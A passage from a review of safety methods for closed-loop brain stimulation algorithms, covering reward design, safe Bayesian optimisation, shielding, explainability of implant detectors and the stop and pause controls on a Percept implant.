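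The effects also varied within the same person. Across repeated sessions, the change in response had a coefficient of variation (the spread divided by the average) of 45 percent for Increase and 66 percent for Decrease. In thirteen cases, a participant did exactly two sessions of the same type, and the algorithm never chose the same phase in both. Humaidan and colleagues infer that the best phase moves from one session to the next. They may be right, but thirteen pairs of random choices among eight phases would also produce no match about 18 percent of the time. The group results show that the algorithm had a real effect, but not that it reliably found the right phase for each participant.

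### Permitted actions and their combined effect

Every pulse in the Decrease sessions came from the approved list, at a strength set by a human, but the participants' motor cortex was still more excitable afterwards. Humaidan and colleagues attribute this to the pairing itself. Stimulating two connected areas a few milliseconds apart, hundreds of times, can strengthen the response whatever the phase, and they also found a rise at random phases when they pooled all three types of session. The algorithm had not learned an unintended strategy; the list restricted each action but not the cumulative effect of 400 of them.

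The reward could not have reflected the problem either, because it was based on responses during the learning period and the rise appeared afterwards. A follow-up project described on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, plans to develop algorithms that continuously monitor the effects of stimulation and maximise beneficial long-term changes in chosen brain networks. This would reveal delayed effects, and would also make lasting change to the brain the algorithm's objective.

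Restricting the action space works best against harms with a known physical link to the action. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026), which trains a controller on a simulated brain, caps the frequency at 180 pulses a second and the current at 250 microamperes. The current cap guards against excessive electrical charge where the electrode meets the tissue, and engineers can calculate that charge from the current and the size of the electrode. They have no comparable way to calculate from a list of phases how excitable someone's motor cortex will be half an hour later.

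The choice of brain region may have protected the Tübingen participants more than the list of phases did. A volunteer whose hand twitches slightly harder than before can still think clearly about whether to continue. The experiment would have been riskier with the coil over a region involved in weighing decisions, even if the algorithm had chosen from the same eight phases.

### Prices hidden in the reward

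The Duke team that trained controllers for four Parkinson's patients restricted the actions too. Gao and colleagues let the algorithm choose any current from zero up to the strength that clinicians had set for continuous DBS. Within that range the reward decided what happened. Let *a* be the chosen current as a share of the clinician's setting. Every two seconds the reward was:

- −0.3 × *a* if beta power was then below a threshold
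- −1 − 0.3 × *a* if it was not

The penalty is therefore 0.3 when full current suppresses the beta activity, 1 when no current is delivered and beta is high, and 1.3 when full current fails to suppress beta. Over a single step, full current has a lower expected penalty than no current only if it raises the chance of low beta by more than 30 percentage points. The constant 0.3 thus determines how much relief justifies the battery power used. The team used the same constant for all four participants, although patients might differ in how willing they are to recharge more often for a small improvement.

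If a patient's symptoms respond to stimulation but their beta power does not, current can only worsen the formula's score, so the best-scoring controller would switch it off. The patients' own ratings might have corrected this, but Gao and colleagues left them out of training because they were collected only once per session, while the reward had to be calculated every two seconds.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

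Bayesian optimisation, the method used in the rat experiment on cognitive control, searches for a good setting in few tries. Its statistical model predicts the likely result of every possible setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm uses both to choose the next setting to test. The ordinary version can test a setting that turns out to hurt, so the safe version tests only settings whose predicted worst case is acceptable.

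*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues, 2022) tested both ordinary and safe Bayesian optimisation in 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake. All had had their implants for months. The algorithm changed the stimulation amplitude, measured in volts, and the choice of electrode contacts. After each change, a smartwatch scored the tremor and the patient rated side effects such as tingling or muscle contractions from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Ten patients used the ordinary version, below a maximum set by a clinician. Seven, including two from the first group, used the safe version, which had to find the tolerable range itself under a ceiling of 5 volts.

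For side effects, the safe rule admits a setting *x* only if

μ(*x*) + β × σ(*x*) < 3

where μ is the predicted side-effect score, σ the uncertainty of that prediction, and β a number that sets how cautious the algorithm is. With β at 2 and invented predictions, three candidate settings might look like this:

| Amplitude | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Worst case | May the algorithm try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
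| 2.0 V | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2.6 V | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | yes |
| 3.0 V | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.2 | no |

The predicted side effect at 3.0 V is fairly mild, but too uncertain for the setting to be permitted. Suppose the algorithm tries 2.6 V and the patient reports a mild side effect. If the uncertainty at 3.0 V then shrinks to 0.5, the worst case there falls to 2.4 and the setting becomes available. The permitted region thus grows outwards from settings already tested. SafeOpt is the best-known algorithm of this kind. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* explains that SafeOpt tests the settings in the permitted region whose results are most uncertain.

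The safe version needed an average of 17.7 tries, against 15.1 with the clinician's limits. An earlier system that stepped through a fixed grid had needed 25.2 in other patients. The automated settings reduced tremor about as much as the clinicians' earlier settings. Of the seven patients in the safe group, three preferred the algorithm's setting, one preferred the clinician's, and three had no preference. Seven people in single sessions are too few to reveal a rare bad reaction. Still, participants had unusual influence because their own reports moved the boundary while the algorithm was running. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a trial of spinal cord stimulation that similarly collected safety scores from the patient and the therapists during the search. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui,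 Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) had already used an earlier method in the same treatment.

The rule's safety guarantee depends on two conditions. The algorithm must start from settings already known to be safe, which for Sarikhani and colleagues was 1 volt on each set of contacts, and the value of β must cover the worst case. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found that all earlier implementations they knew of replaced the theoretically justified value with a rule of thumb, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. The justified value depends on a bound on how complicated the unknown response can be, which engineers cannot reliably derive from prior knowledge. In simulations, setting the bound too low led to significant safety violations. Setting it too high can leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point, according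 to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). A newer method in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the bound from the data.

Fiedler and colleagues propose relying instead on an assumption that a specialist can judge about how steeply the response can change. Suppose side effects never rise by more than two points per volt and a patient's rating is never off by more than half a point. Then an increase of less than 1.25 volts from a setting with a reported score of 0 cannot produce a severe effect. Sarikhani and colleagues had added a similar limit. Because their variant of the algorithm was known to expand its safe region aggressively, they capped each expansion at 1 volt for simple contact settings if the patient had felt nothing and at 0.5 volts after a mild side effect. They stopped expansion after a moderate one. The 1-volt cap prevents a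 severe effect only if side effects rise by less than three points per volt. That may hold for tingling, but it is a poor assumption for a seizure, which can start abruptly once the current crosses a threshold.

Psychiatric uses pose another problem because the effects are small compared with the noise. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated searches for the best stimulation settings at different effect sizes, measured by Cohen's *d* (the average change divided by the spread of single measurements). Below a *d* of 0.3, the standard methods did not consistently find the best settings and tested too many settings at the edges of the permitted region, where the model was least certain. In one study of DBS and reaction times in people, *d* was only 0.185. A participant in such an experiment could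 therefore spend much of it at the limits of what the safety rule allows, while producing little useful information. In the simulations, a modified search that avoids the edges worked down to a *d* of 0.1.

### Shielding

A shield is a separate program between the learning algorithm and the stimulator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put it. It can act before the algorithm chooses, by giving it a list of currently safe actions, or afterward, by checking the proposed action and substituting a safe one if necessary. Either way, it interferes only when an action could lead to a safety violation. The limits a clinician sets on an adaptive implant already work like a very simple shield placed after the choice.

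A full shield can enforce rules about sequences of actions, which a fixed list cannot. For example, a hypothetical rule might allow an implant to deliver more than 2.5 mA for at most 60 minutes a day. If the current is 3.0 mA and the device lowers it by 0.2 mA a minute, reaching 2.5 mA takes two and a half minutes. The shield therefore has to start lowering the current once the day's total time above 2.5 mA reaches 57.5 minutes, because waiting until 60 would break the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues compute such moves in advance by treating safety as a game against the environment and ruling out every state from which the environment could force a violation.

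To provide a guarantee, the shield needs a written specification and a model of the environment that covers everything the real one might do. The guarantee holds however the learning algorithm works, even when nobody can follow its reasoning. Shields remain a standard tool, and the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers them together with action masks, which remove forbidden choices.

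The model in the example had to describe only a clock and a ramp. In Tübingen, a shield could sensibly have capped the number of pulse pairs per session. But it would have needed a model of how the cortex changes over the following half hour to prevent a lasting rise in excitability. With a model conservative enough to be trusted, the shield might have blocked the whole experiment, because the researchers were stimulating people partly to learn how the cortex changes.

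### Freezing the rule and limiting its changes

An algorithm that learns between sessions, as in the Duke trial, does not change its rule while the patient is connected. Patients still undergo experimentation, because the algorithm needs records of what happens at many different currents. Gao and colleagues collected the early records by having a controller pick currents at random, above a minimum chosen for the patient's safety and comfort. They did this in a clinic, under supervision, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes.

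Between visits, the team compared new controllers by running them against a learned model of the patient's responses. This check is limited by the records behind it, which offer little evidence about brain states that never occurred in the clinic. The original network was also too large to run comfortably within the two-second cycle, so the researchers trained a much smaller network to imitate it and tested both on patients. A team that freezes a rule needs to test the exact version it will install, because a copy can differ from the original in situations missing from the training data.

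Both versions used 20 to 55 percent less stimulation energy than continuous DBS. Symptom relief was similar, but this finding is less certain because tests on four patients can miss small differences.

A frozen rule goes out of date just as a fixed threshold does, so some engineers would let the algorithm keep learning. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) proposes a controller that trains on a model of the brain and then keeps adjusting itself slightly in each patient, with no further tuning by a neurologist. In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) use a controller with no prior training. It tries combinations of frequency and amplitude and tracks which ones work. They argue that it is simple enough for clinicians to understand and adjust, which would be an advantage over a neural network. They have shown its performance only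 on a computer model.

A team can limit how fast a rule changes instead of freezing it or letting it change freely. Gao and colleagues used smaller learning rates when they refined a controller that had already performed well than when they trained one from scratch. A smaller learning rate shrinks each correction to the network, but thousands of small corrections can still add up to a very different rule. A stricter approach would be to run a week of recorded brain signals through both the old and new rules, and reject the update if the currents they produced ever differed by more than, say, 0.2 mA.

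Even then, each new rule has to be compared with a fixed reference. If each day's rule may differ from the previous day's by up to 0.05 mA, the current can move by 1.5 mA in a month without breaking the limit. Slow change is also harder for the participant to notice and object to, because it may not cause the tingling that a sudden jump can.

### Stopping on unfamiliar signals

An algorithm can also monitor its own inputs and stop learning when they no longer resemble the data it learned from. The Tübingen team excluded 18 of 88 sessions from its analysis because the participant's mu rhythm was too faint against the background noise. When the rhythm is that weak, the system cannot time its pulses well, and the algorithm learns from rewards that have little to do with the phase it chose. The team based the exclusions on recordings made before the learning period, so it could have used the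 same criterion to cancel a session in advance and spare the participant 400 pulse pairs of little scientific value. The paper does not describe an automatic stop of this kind.

Safe Bayesian optimisation has a partial safeguard built in. The model's uncertainty grows with distance from the settings already tested, so the algorithm avoids settings far from them. It has no equivalent safeguard for unfamiliar states of the patient. Sarikhani and colleagues saw tremor vary widely in two patients regardless of the stimulation, and noted that tremor can ease when a person relaxes and worsen when they are nervous or talking. A clinician in the room would take these causes into account, but the smartwatch could not distinguish them, so the algorithm might attribute an improvement to the stimulation when the patient had relaxed.

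The detector also needs a threshold for how unfamiliar a signal must be to trigger it. If the threshold is too low, the detector will interrupt treatment whenever the participant does something new, such as taking up swimming, but if it is too high, the detector will miss signals it is meant to catch. Because the detector can only compare a signal with past signals, no threshold would catch a harmful effect that looks like an ordinary good day in the recordings.

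### Writing loss of control as a number

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define safety to include having the right objective, so they consider an algorithm unsafe if its reward differs from what people actually want, however well it is built. They also require a way for humans to intervene, but doubt that this alone makes a system safe. By that standard, the methods above address only part of the problem, because each requires someone to specify the harm beforehand.

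Sarikhani and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their algorithm minimised the change in tremor plus a penalty of 1 for a mild side effect, 4 for a moderate one and 5 for a severe one. A two-point improvement with a mild side effect therefore scored the same as a one-point improvement with none, whether the side effect was a tingling arm or slurred speech. Two patients had worse tremor control on the algorithm's setting than on the clinician's, even though the safety rule and the search had both worked. This was probably because they shook most when writing and drawing spirals, and the automated test included neither task.

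A change in how someone makes decisions is much harder to add to a score than a change in handwriting. The experiment in rats that tuned stimulation for faster reactions suggests a test case. Suppose a similar algorithm tunes a person's stimulation and finds a current at which she answers quickly because she has stopped considering alternatives. The current is on the permitted list. She feels well and rates her side effects at 0, so safe Bayesian optimisation treats the setting as safe. The shield finds no violation because its specification covers only current and time. If the algorithm learned offline, the records contain her reaction times but nothing about how she reached her answers. Her brain signals stay within their usual range. She passes every check and the reward rises, even though she has lost some authorship of her decisions.

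Researchers could specify part of what is missing. At random moments, they could ask the participant to press the stop button within ten seconds and treat a failure like a severe side effect. This would test whether she can stop the system when asked, but not whether she would think of stopping it herself. They could also ask whether she wants to continue, both during stimulation and after its effects have worn off, and limit how often the two answers may differ. However, a difference does not show which answer is more her own. A patient whose apathy lifts under stimulation may make different choices because she is now able to make them, and an algorithm that kept her answers identical would preserve the apathy. A reward based on self-reported mood has the same problem.

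The search itself could also make any such number less reliable. If the best reaction times lie just inside the limit on disagreement, the algorithm will concentrate its search there, where small errors in measuring disagreement matter most.

A team could protect participants without relying on a number by allowing the rule to change only between sessions, once stimulation is off and its effects have worn off, and only if the participant agrees to the new version. Gao and colleagues' schedule of monthly visits would allow time for this. The participant would not need to define loss of control in advance, but would need to understand what the new rule does differently.

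## Explaining the algorithm's decisions to participants and clinicians

A participant who has to approve each new version of an algorithm needs some account of what it does. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why the algorithm acted as it did, in a form they can use. Engineers can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to read directly, or they can use a separate program to explain a complicated model's outputs afterwards. People who read an interpretable model see the actual rule that runs the device, but an explanation computed afterwards may not match the rule it describes.

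### A detector that people can read

Medtronic's Summit RC+S is a research implant with a built-in linear detector. It multiplies each of several measurements by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Prosky, Cagle and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Closed-Loop Strategies for Deep Brain Stimulation*, explain how to set up this detector and its predecessor, drawing on six patients with chronic pain. The patients reported their pain several times a day for up to 12 weeks while the implant recorded. The researchers then looked for frequency bands whose power rose and fell with the pain. In simplified form, the detector calculates

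D = w₁ × (P₁ − m₁) / s₁ + w₂ × (P₂ − m₂) / s₂ + …

where each P is the power in one band and w is that band's weight. The constants m and s put bands of very different strength on a common scale. If D stays above the threshold for a set number of readings, the implant changes the stimulation.

Suppose a detector has two inputs on a common scale. One is a band that tracks pain and has a weight of 2. The other picks up the electrical trace of the stimulation itself and has a weight of −1. The threshold is 2. These numbers are invented.

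| Situation | Pain band | Stimulation band | D | What the implant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pain, stimulation off | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | stays off |
| Severe pain, stimulation off | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | switches on |
| Severe pain, stimulation on | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | switches off |

In the last row, electrical noise from the stimulation has pushed the pain band up to 2.0. Without the stimulation band, D would be 4.0 and the implant could keep itself on indefinitely. Prosky and colleagues describe a negative weight on the stimulation band as one way to prevent that. Anyone who has the weights can also see that the implant switches off while the pain is as bad as before, which the patient should know.

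Settings used in practice can be even simpler. Gilron, Little and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep-Aware Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Control*, had four people with Parkinson's disease use two of these detectors at home, one for movement symptoms and one for sleep. In one patient, the movement detector averaged the power of a single band near 65 Hz over 30 seconds. High power in this band suggests a risk of dyskinesia, so the device lowered the current to 2.7 mA when the power was high and raised it to 3.1 mA when the power was low. During sleep, it kept the current at 2.7 mA regardless of the power in this band. A clinician could explain that rule in two or three sentences. But the RC+S accepts up to eight bands, and its two detectors can combine into nine states. The arithmetic is no harder with these more complex settings, but few people could predict the result without a computer.

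In *A translational platform for prototyping closed-loop neuromodulation systems* (2013), Afshar, Khambhati and colleagues at Medtronic chose a linear detector for an earlier research implant because it offered a good balance of battery use, speed and accuracy. But they had clinicians in mind when they separated the part that estimates the patient's state from the part that selects the stimulation. Doctors also diagnose before they treat, and the separation lets them check each part. It also helps patients, who may agree that the implant has correctly detected sleep but still want a different current at night.

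The same implant can also carry out decisions made by a rule that nobody can read. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023) describes clinic sessions in which controllers trained by reinforcement learning ran on a tablet and set the RC+S's current every two seconds. Approval of the hardware therefore does not guarantee that people can read the rule, because that depends on the software a team runs.

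### What SHAP shows about a decision

A neural network has too many weights for a person to understand its outputs by reading them. One common way to explain these outputs is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's output on this occasion and its average output. To find each input's share, SHAP calculates how much the output changes when that input's value becomes known, then averages the change over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

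A hypothetical network estimates the probability that a patient is in severe pain from theta power (4 to 8 Hz) and gamma power (a much faster rhythm). Its average output is 20 percent. On one occasion, its estimate is 50 percent given only theta power, 30 percent given only gamma power, and 90 percent given both. Theta power raises the estimate by 30 percentage points when added first and 60 when added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 45. Gamma power raises it by 10 or 40, so its SHAP value is 25. The two values add up to 70, the difference between the average output and the 90 percent estimate.

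With eight inputs there are 256 combinations to evaluate, so programs usually estimate the SHAP values. They also have to fill in each hidden input, typically with readings from other occasions. This can create combinations of readings that never occur in a real brain, such as strong stimulation with no electrical noise, and the network's outputs for them then affect the explanation. For a linear detector with independent inputs, each SHAP value is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which can be calculated from the weights and a record of past readings without SHAP.

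SHAP values describe the model's behaviour but do not show what causes the symptom. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) quotes a clinician who described a project in which a hormone level was important for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level only indicated that a patient was taking a drug reserved for the very sick. An importance score for the hormone could be accurate, since the model did rely on it, but changing the hormone level would not have made anyone better.

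A closed loop makes it even harder to infer causes, because beta activity and the current influence each other, and recordings made while the loop is running mix the two effects. To separate them, researchers have to change the current independently of the signal and see what happens to the symptom. *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio et al., 2026) goes too far in saying that SHAP has revealed upper-beta activity to be one of the "key determinants" of quality of life after DBS. SHAP can show only that a model used upper-beta activity to predict quality of life.

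### How many studies explain their algorithms

Few published studies of closed-loop neurotechnology use an explicit method to explain their algorithms. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2010 and January 2025 and found that only 14, about 9 percent, did so. Six used feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by how much they matter, and four used SHAP. Some of the 14 did not explain a device's actions. One predicted complications of deep brain stimulation surgery from factors such as age and body mass index, and another predicted the severity of tinnitus.

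People may still be able to understand the other 91 percent. The review excluded threshold-based algorithms, the kind that approved adaptive implants use. Thirty of the included studies used linear discriminant analysis, the technique behind the RC+S detector, but most of those did not count as explained.

Counting explainability differently produces a very different figure. Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, reviewed 239 studies and found some form of explainability in 66.1 percent. That figure includes models that are readable in themselves. Feature importance appeared in 94 studies, but methods for explaining a finished model appeared in only 5.43 percent. The two reviews cover different sets of studies, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. Souei and colleagues also found that just 12.9 percent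 of studies described an interface designed to help clinicians make decisions. An importance plot in a journal article may help other engineers, but it doesn't help a patient decide whether to keep a device on.

In their 2026 review, Schopp and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to hardware. Implants have little memory, computing power and battery capacity, and some must respond at once. Several teams propose doing the heavy computing in the cloud, which creates privacy problems because brain recordings have to leave the device. The hardware limits are a smaller obstacle for explanations than for control, because a clinic computer can calculate the reasons for a decision later if the implant has kept the necessary data.

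### What clinicians want to know

The 2025 interview study asked 20 clinicians what they would want explained. Thirteen were neurologists, five were neurosurgeons and two were psychiatrists, and all worked with closed-loop neurotechnology in Germany or Switzerland. The researchers found them through publications, clinic websites, a German registry of DBS centres and referrals from other experts. The semi-structured interviews lasted 20 to 43 minutes, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes.

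Nine of the 20 clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Six acknowledged that AI models are opaque but were willing to use them anyway. Only three brought up formal explanation methods without being prompted. The clinicians' strongest concerns, expressed by 11 of them, were whether the output is safe, helps the patient and makes clinical sense. Seven wanted clearly defined safety boundaries, for example to prevent a harmful action while a patient is driving. Four doubted that training data could represent the full range of patients' symptoms, and nine thought charts or summary statistics would help them judge the data.

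These clinicians wanted evidence that the algorithm works and stays within limits, and wanted to know whether it had been trained on data from patients like theirs. These demands are reasonable, but the sample was only 20 clinicians, 18 of them men. They also had little experience with AI in closed-loop devices, so their priorities may change once they have to explain an algorithm's mistake to a patient.

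The researchers also describe an obstacle they call "dual-layer opacity". A doctor who cannot follow an algorithm that uses blood pressure at least knows what blood pressure is, but few doctors can interpret a raw local field potential. The same problem limits readable detectors, because a neurologist can learn little from a weight of 2 on a theta band until someone connects the band to a symptom.

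The study included no patients, so one clinician's remark that AI and training data were irrelevant to 99.9 percent of them is only a doctor's impression of what patients want. In their 2026 proposal, Schopp and colleagues claim the opposite, that patients have a greater need for explanation because opacity seems to undermine their autonomy, but the article they cite for this is titled *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* *From Dyad to Triad* (2026) showed videos to stroke survivors, caregivers and clinicians to find out what they needed to understand about AI in rehabilitation. It argues that explanations for patients should help them act, correct themselves and judge how far to trust the system, whereas explanations for clinicians tend to justify a decision. It also notes that about 30 percent of stroke patients have aphasia, an impairment of language, so they may not understand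 a written explanation.

### The NeuroXplain proposal

In *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, Schopp and colleagues use the clinicians' answers to design NeuroXplain, which adds an explanation dashboard to the Summit RC+S. They call the implant's detector a linear support vector machine, while Prosky and colleagues call it a linear discriminant. The two methods calculate the weights differently, but both produce a weighted sum and a threshold.

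The dashboard would show a clinician timestamped local field potentials for a chosen period, the patient's activity, the current stimulation settings, and symptoms such as rigidity where sensors can measure them. It would present a recommended setting with its expected benefit, its possible side effects, and whether clinical evidence supports the recommendation. Confidence intervals would show the model's uncertainty. The published mock-up uses dummy data, and the paper reports no test with clinicians or patients.

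Clinicians would approve or reject recommendations at routine programming visits and label them "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant". The system would log every override with the input data and the model's parameters, so that engineers could investigate the disagreement and retrain the model. It would automatically label a case "matched" when the clinician's choice agreed with the algorithm's. This saves time, but the label is the same whether the clinician checked the setting carefully or approved it because the clinic was running late. If engineers retrain the model on those labels, it may treat settings that clinicians never examined as ones they endorsed.

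Patients would get much less. Their handheld programmer would show the therapy's status in plain language that requires no knowledge of AI. They could always switch off the device, and they could also switch off the sensors or turn them down. But Schopp and colleagues write that patients, "depending on their condition", should not face decisions about the stimulation paradigm, the overall scheme for delivering stimulation.

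This restriction is understandable, since choosing between unfamiliar schemes may burden someone who is severely ill, and a bad choice could do harm. But the proposal does not specify which conditions would justify the restriction, or who would decide. The ADAPT-PD participants were split almost evenly between the two adaptive modes, so a clinician choosing for them would often have guessed wrong. The restriction also lets the patient stop the device but gives them little say in its goal, and a plain-language status message cannot make up for that. A patient who wants less stimulation at night, for example, should not have to choose between the present scheme and none.

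The authors declare that Schopp works for Boston Consulting Group, which also funded her doctoral scholarship. Ienca has advised the OECD, the Council of Europe, the UN and the European Parliament on neurotechnology policy, and sits on the ethics board of IDUN Technologies, which makes EEG earbuds. Bavaria's Hightech Agenda funded the work. Schopp and Ienca also co-wrote the interview study and the review that produced the 9 percent figure. Much of the evidence for the proposal therefore comes from its own authors.

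### Whether an opaque algorithm is acceptable

Researchers disagree about whether such explanations are worth having. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the original model, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. Some studies in the 2026 review also favour linear models or decision trees, though the review notes that simple models sometimes predict less well.

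Others would rely on a black box if trials show it works. The interview study quotes the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that medicine already uses treatments without knowing how they work. Several of the clinicians said the same of DBS.

This argument is strongest when observers can measure the result, as with tremor. But it depends on the algorithm having been validated, and Souei and colleagues found that only 2 of 73 studies of AI in adaptive DBS had tested their system on independent patients from another institution. A trial also validates a particular version of an algorithm, so if the algorithm keeps learning, a patient may soon be using a version that no trial has tested. And a trial that measures tremor and mood may miss a change in how people make decisions.

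Schopp and colleagues take a third view, that how much explanation is necessary depends on who it is for. A regulator may need a full record, a neurologist a graph of symptoms and settings, and a patient a short reason. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI that diagnoses disease in sub-Saharan Africa, similarly recommends technical detail for clinicians and a plain account in the local language for patients. This advice about presentation is sensible, but it does not settle the dispute, because someone still has to show that the short reason is true.

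The case for a readable rule in closed-loop brain interfaces is strongest where the outcome is hard to check, as with mood or decision-making. If a complex model treats such a condition clearly better, a team could still keep the final step readable by having the model estimate the participant's state and using a short table to set the current for each state. The participant could then understand what the device may do, even if nobody could fully explain how the model reached its estimate.

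### Before consent, during use and after an incident

Before consent, the algorithm has made no decisions about the participant, so the explanation needs to cover how the device will behave: what it measures, what it tries to raise or lower, the most it can do, and what may change later. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025) call for consent procedures tailored to adaptive systems in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*. Researchers could test whether participants understand an explanation by asking them to predict, for example, what the implant will probably do if they take their medication two hours late. A correct answer shows more understanding than reciting that the implant uses a linear discriminant.

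Explaining individual decisions as they happen is close to useless in a fast loop. A controller that acts every two seconds makes 43,200 decisions a day, and even Gilron and colleagues' detector, which decides every 30 seconds, makes 2,880. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking* describes an RC+S programmed to change the current only while the opposite leg swings forward. Participants could not read an explanation in the time a leg takes to swing, and trying to might make them trip.

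A summary of a longer period can be more useful if it gives the participant something to act on. In the earlier example of an implant that mistook movement noise for beta activity, the message "current increased because beta power is high" would have accurately described the rule but falsely reassured the patient. "Current has been at its upper limit for an hour" would have given the patient a reason to call the clinic.

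An accurate explanation goes out of date when the rule changes. Suppose the pain detector in the first table learns during use and lowers the weight of the pain band from 2 to 1.2. In severe pain, D is now 1.6 instead of 2.8, so the implant stays off. A participant who was told that it switches on at this level of pain will expect relief and not get it. If the team compares the old and new rules on recorded signals before each update, it can tell the participant what would change in practice, such as "the new version would have left stimulation off on three afternoons when the old one switched it on". When the rule changes every few seconds, there is no time for this, so the participant can only consent to the limits within which it may change.

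An explanation that misrepresents the algorithm's decision can be worse than none. For NeuroXplain, Schopp and colleagues mention the option of pairing a black-box model with a simpler one that imitates it and is easier to explain. If the two models agreed 95 percent of the time, a controller that made a decision every two seconds would still make 2,160 decisions a day that the explanation got wrong. These errors would probably cluster in unusual situations, where the simpler model has had little training data and the participant most wants a reason. Someone who believed the explanation might change their medication or refuse a useful update because of something the algorithm never did.

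Explanations written by a language model carry the same risk and are easier to believe. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), human evaluators judged more than 90 percent of the explanations for an insulin system to be consistent with the sensor data. This is encouraging, but an explanation can fit the data without giving the actual reason for a dose. A stricter test would change the input cited in the explanation and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies.

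After an incident, investigators have time to examine a single decision in detail. The RC+S can log its detector states, and Gilron and colleagues' patients downloaded their logs every day. The researchers also used the recorded data to simulate what the movement detector would have done at night without the sleep detector, and found that it would have changed state many times. An investigator could use the same method to find out whether a different threshold would have prevented an incident.

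A log of the implant's states shows when it changed its behaviour, but not whether a brain rhythm or a movement artefact caused the change. To find the cause, an investigator needs the underlying signal. *Analysis-rcs-data*, an open-source toolbox, can recompute the detector's power inputs on an ordinary computer, but only from recordings streamed from the implant at the time. If the algorithm learns, the investigator also needs the version that was running, because the current one may produce a different output from the same signal. Saving both the signal and the version takes memory and battery power, so a team has to decide before the first session which incidents it wants to be able to explain.

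## Stop, pause and fallback controls

A participant who learns that the current has been at its upper limit for an hour needs a way to respond. They may be able to switch stimulation off, pause the algorithm, change the current themselves or choose another programme. A clinician or experimenter may also step in. These overrides differ mainly in the state in which they leave the participant.

### The controls on a Percept implant

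People with a Percept implant control it with a handset that runs an app called My DBS Therapy and a hand-held communicator that links the handset to the implant. According to Medtronic's *Percept PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* (2025), the patient switches on both devices, unlocks the handset, opens the app and taps "connect". The communicator must be within a metre of the implant, according to Medtronic's 2024 quick guide, *DBS therapy patient programmer*.

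To stop stimulation, the patient taps the off button and confirms in a pop-up message. They may have to hold the communicator over the implant for this to work. Switching therapy back on restores the last active settings, so a patient who turned the device off to stop the adaptive programme may restart it.

A separate button pauses adaptive therapy. The implant then returns to continuous stimulation at a fixed level that the clinician has programmed, and the current does not follow the brain signal again until the patient taps "resume". The FDA points out that pausing is therefore different from turning stimulation off.

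The clinician decides whether the patient gets any further controls. These can include a choice of preset programmes, called "groups", and arrows that raise or lower the current for each side of the body. An arrow turns grey when the patient reaches the limit in that direction, and a "revert" button restores the clinician's settings.

| Override | Who can use it | How soon it can act | What follows |
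|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Patient or helper | Once the app has connected | No stimulation |
| Pausing adaptation | Patient or helper | Once the app has connected | A fixed current set by the clinician |
| Adjusting the current | Patient, if the clinician allows it | Once the app has connected | The same programme with more or less current |
| Changing group | Patient, if the clinician has set up groups | Once the app has connected | Another preset programme |
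| Clinician's stop | Clinician with a separate programmer | Usually at the next visit | Whatever the clinician sets |
| Experimenter's stop | Staff at the session | Within seconds, if they are watching | Depends on the design of the experiment |

Medtronic's guides don't specify how fast the implant responds to a command, but the time a patient takes to reach the button probably matters more. If a patient notices a problem immediately but needs 40 seconds to switch everything on, connect and tap "pause", a rising current in dual-threshold mode with the default ramp would by then be about a quarter of the way from its lower limit to its upper one. In single-threshold mode, the current could have moved between the limits dozens of times in those 40 seconds.

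Stopping through a clinician is slower still, because someone has to report a problem and the clinician has to review it. During the long-term follow-up of ADAPT-PD, clinicians withdrew two participants from the trial. Adaptive stimulation was not controlling one participant's symptoms well enough, and the other had fallen after receiving more stimulation overall than before, with no clear benefit.

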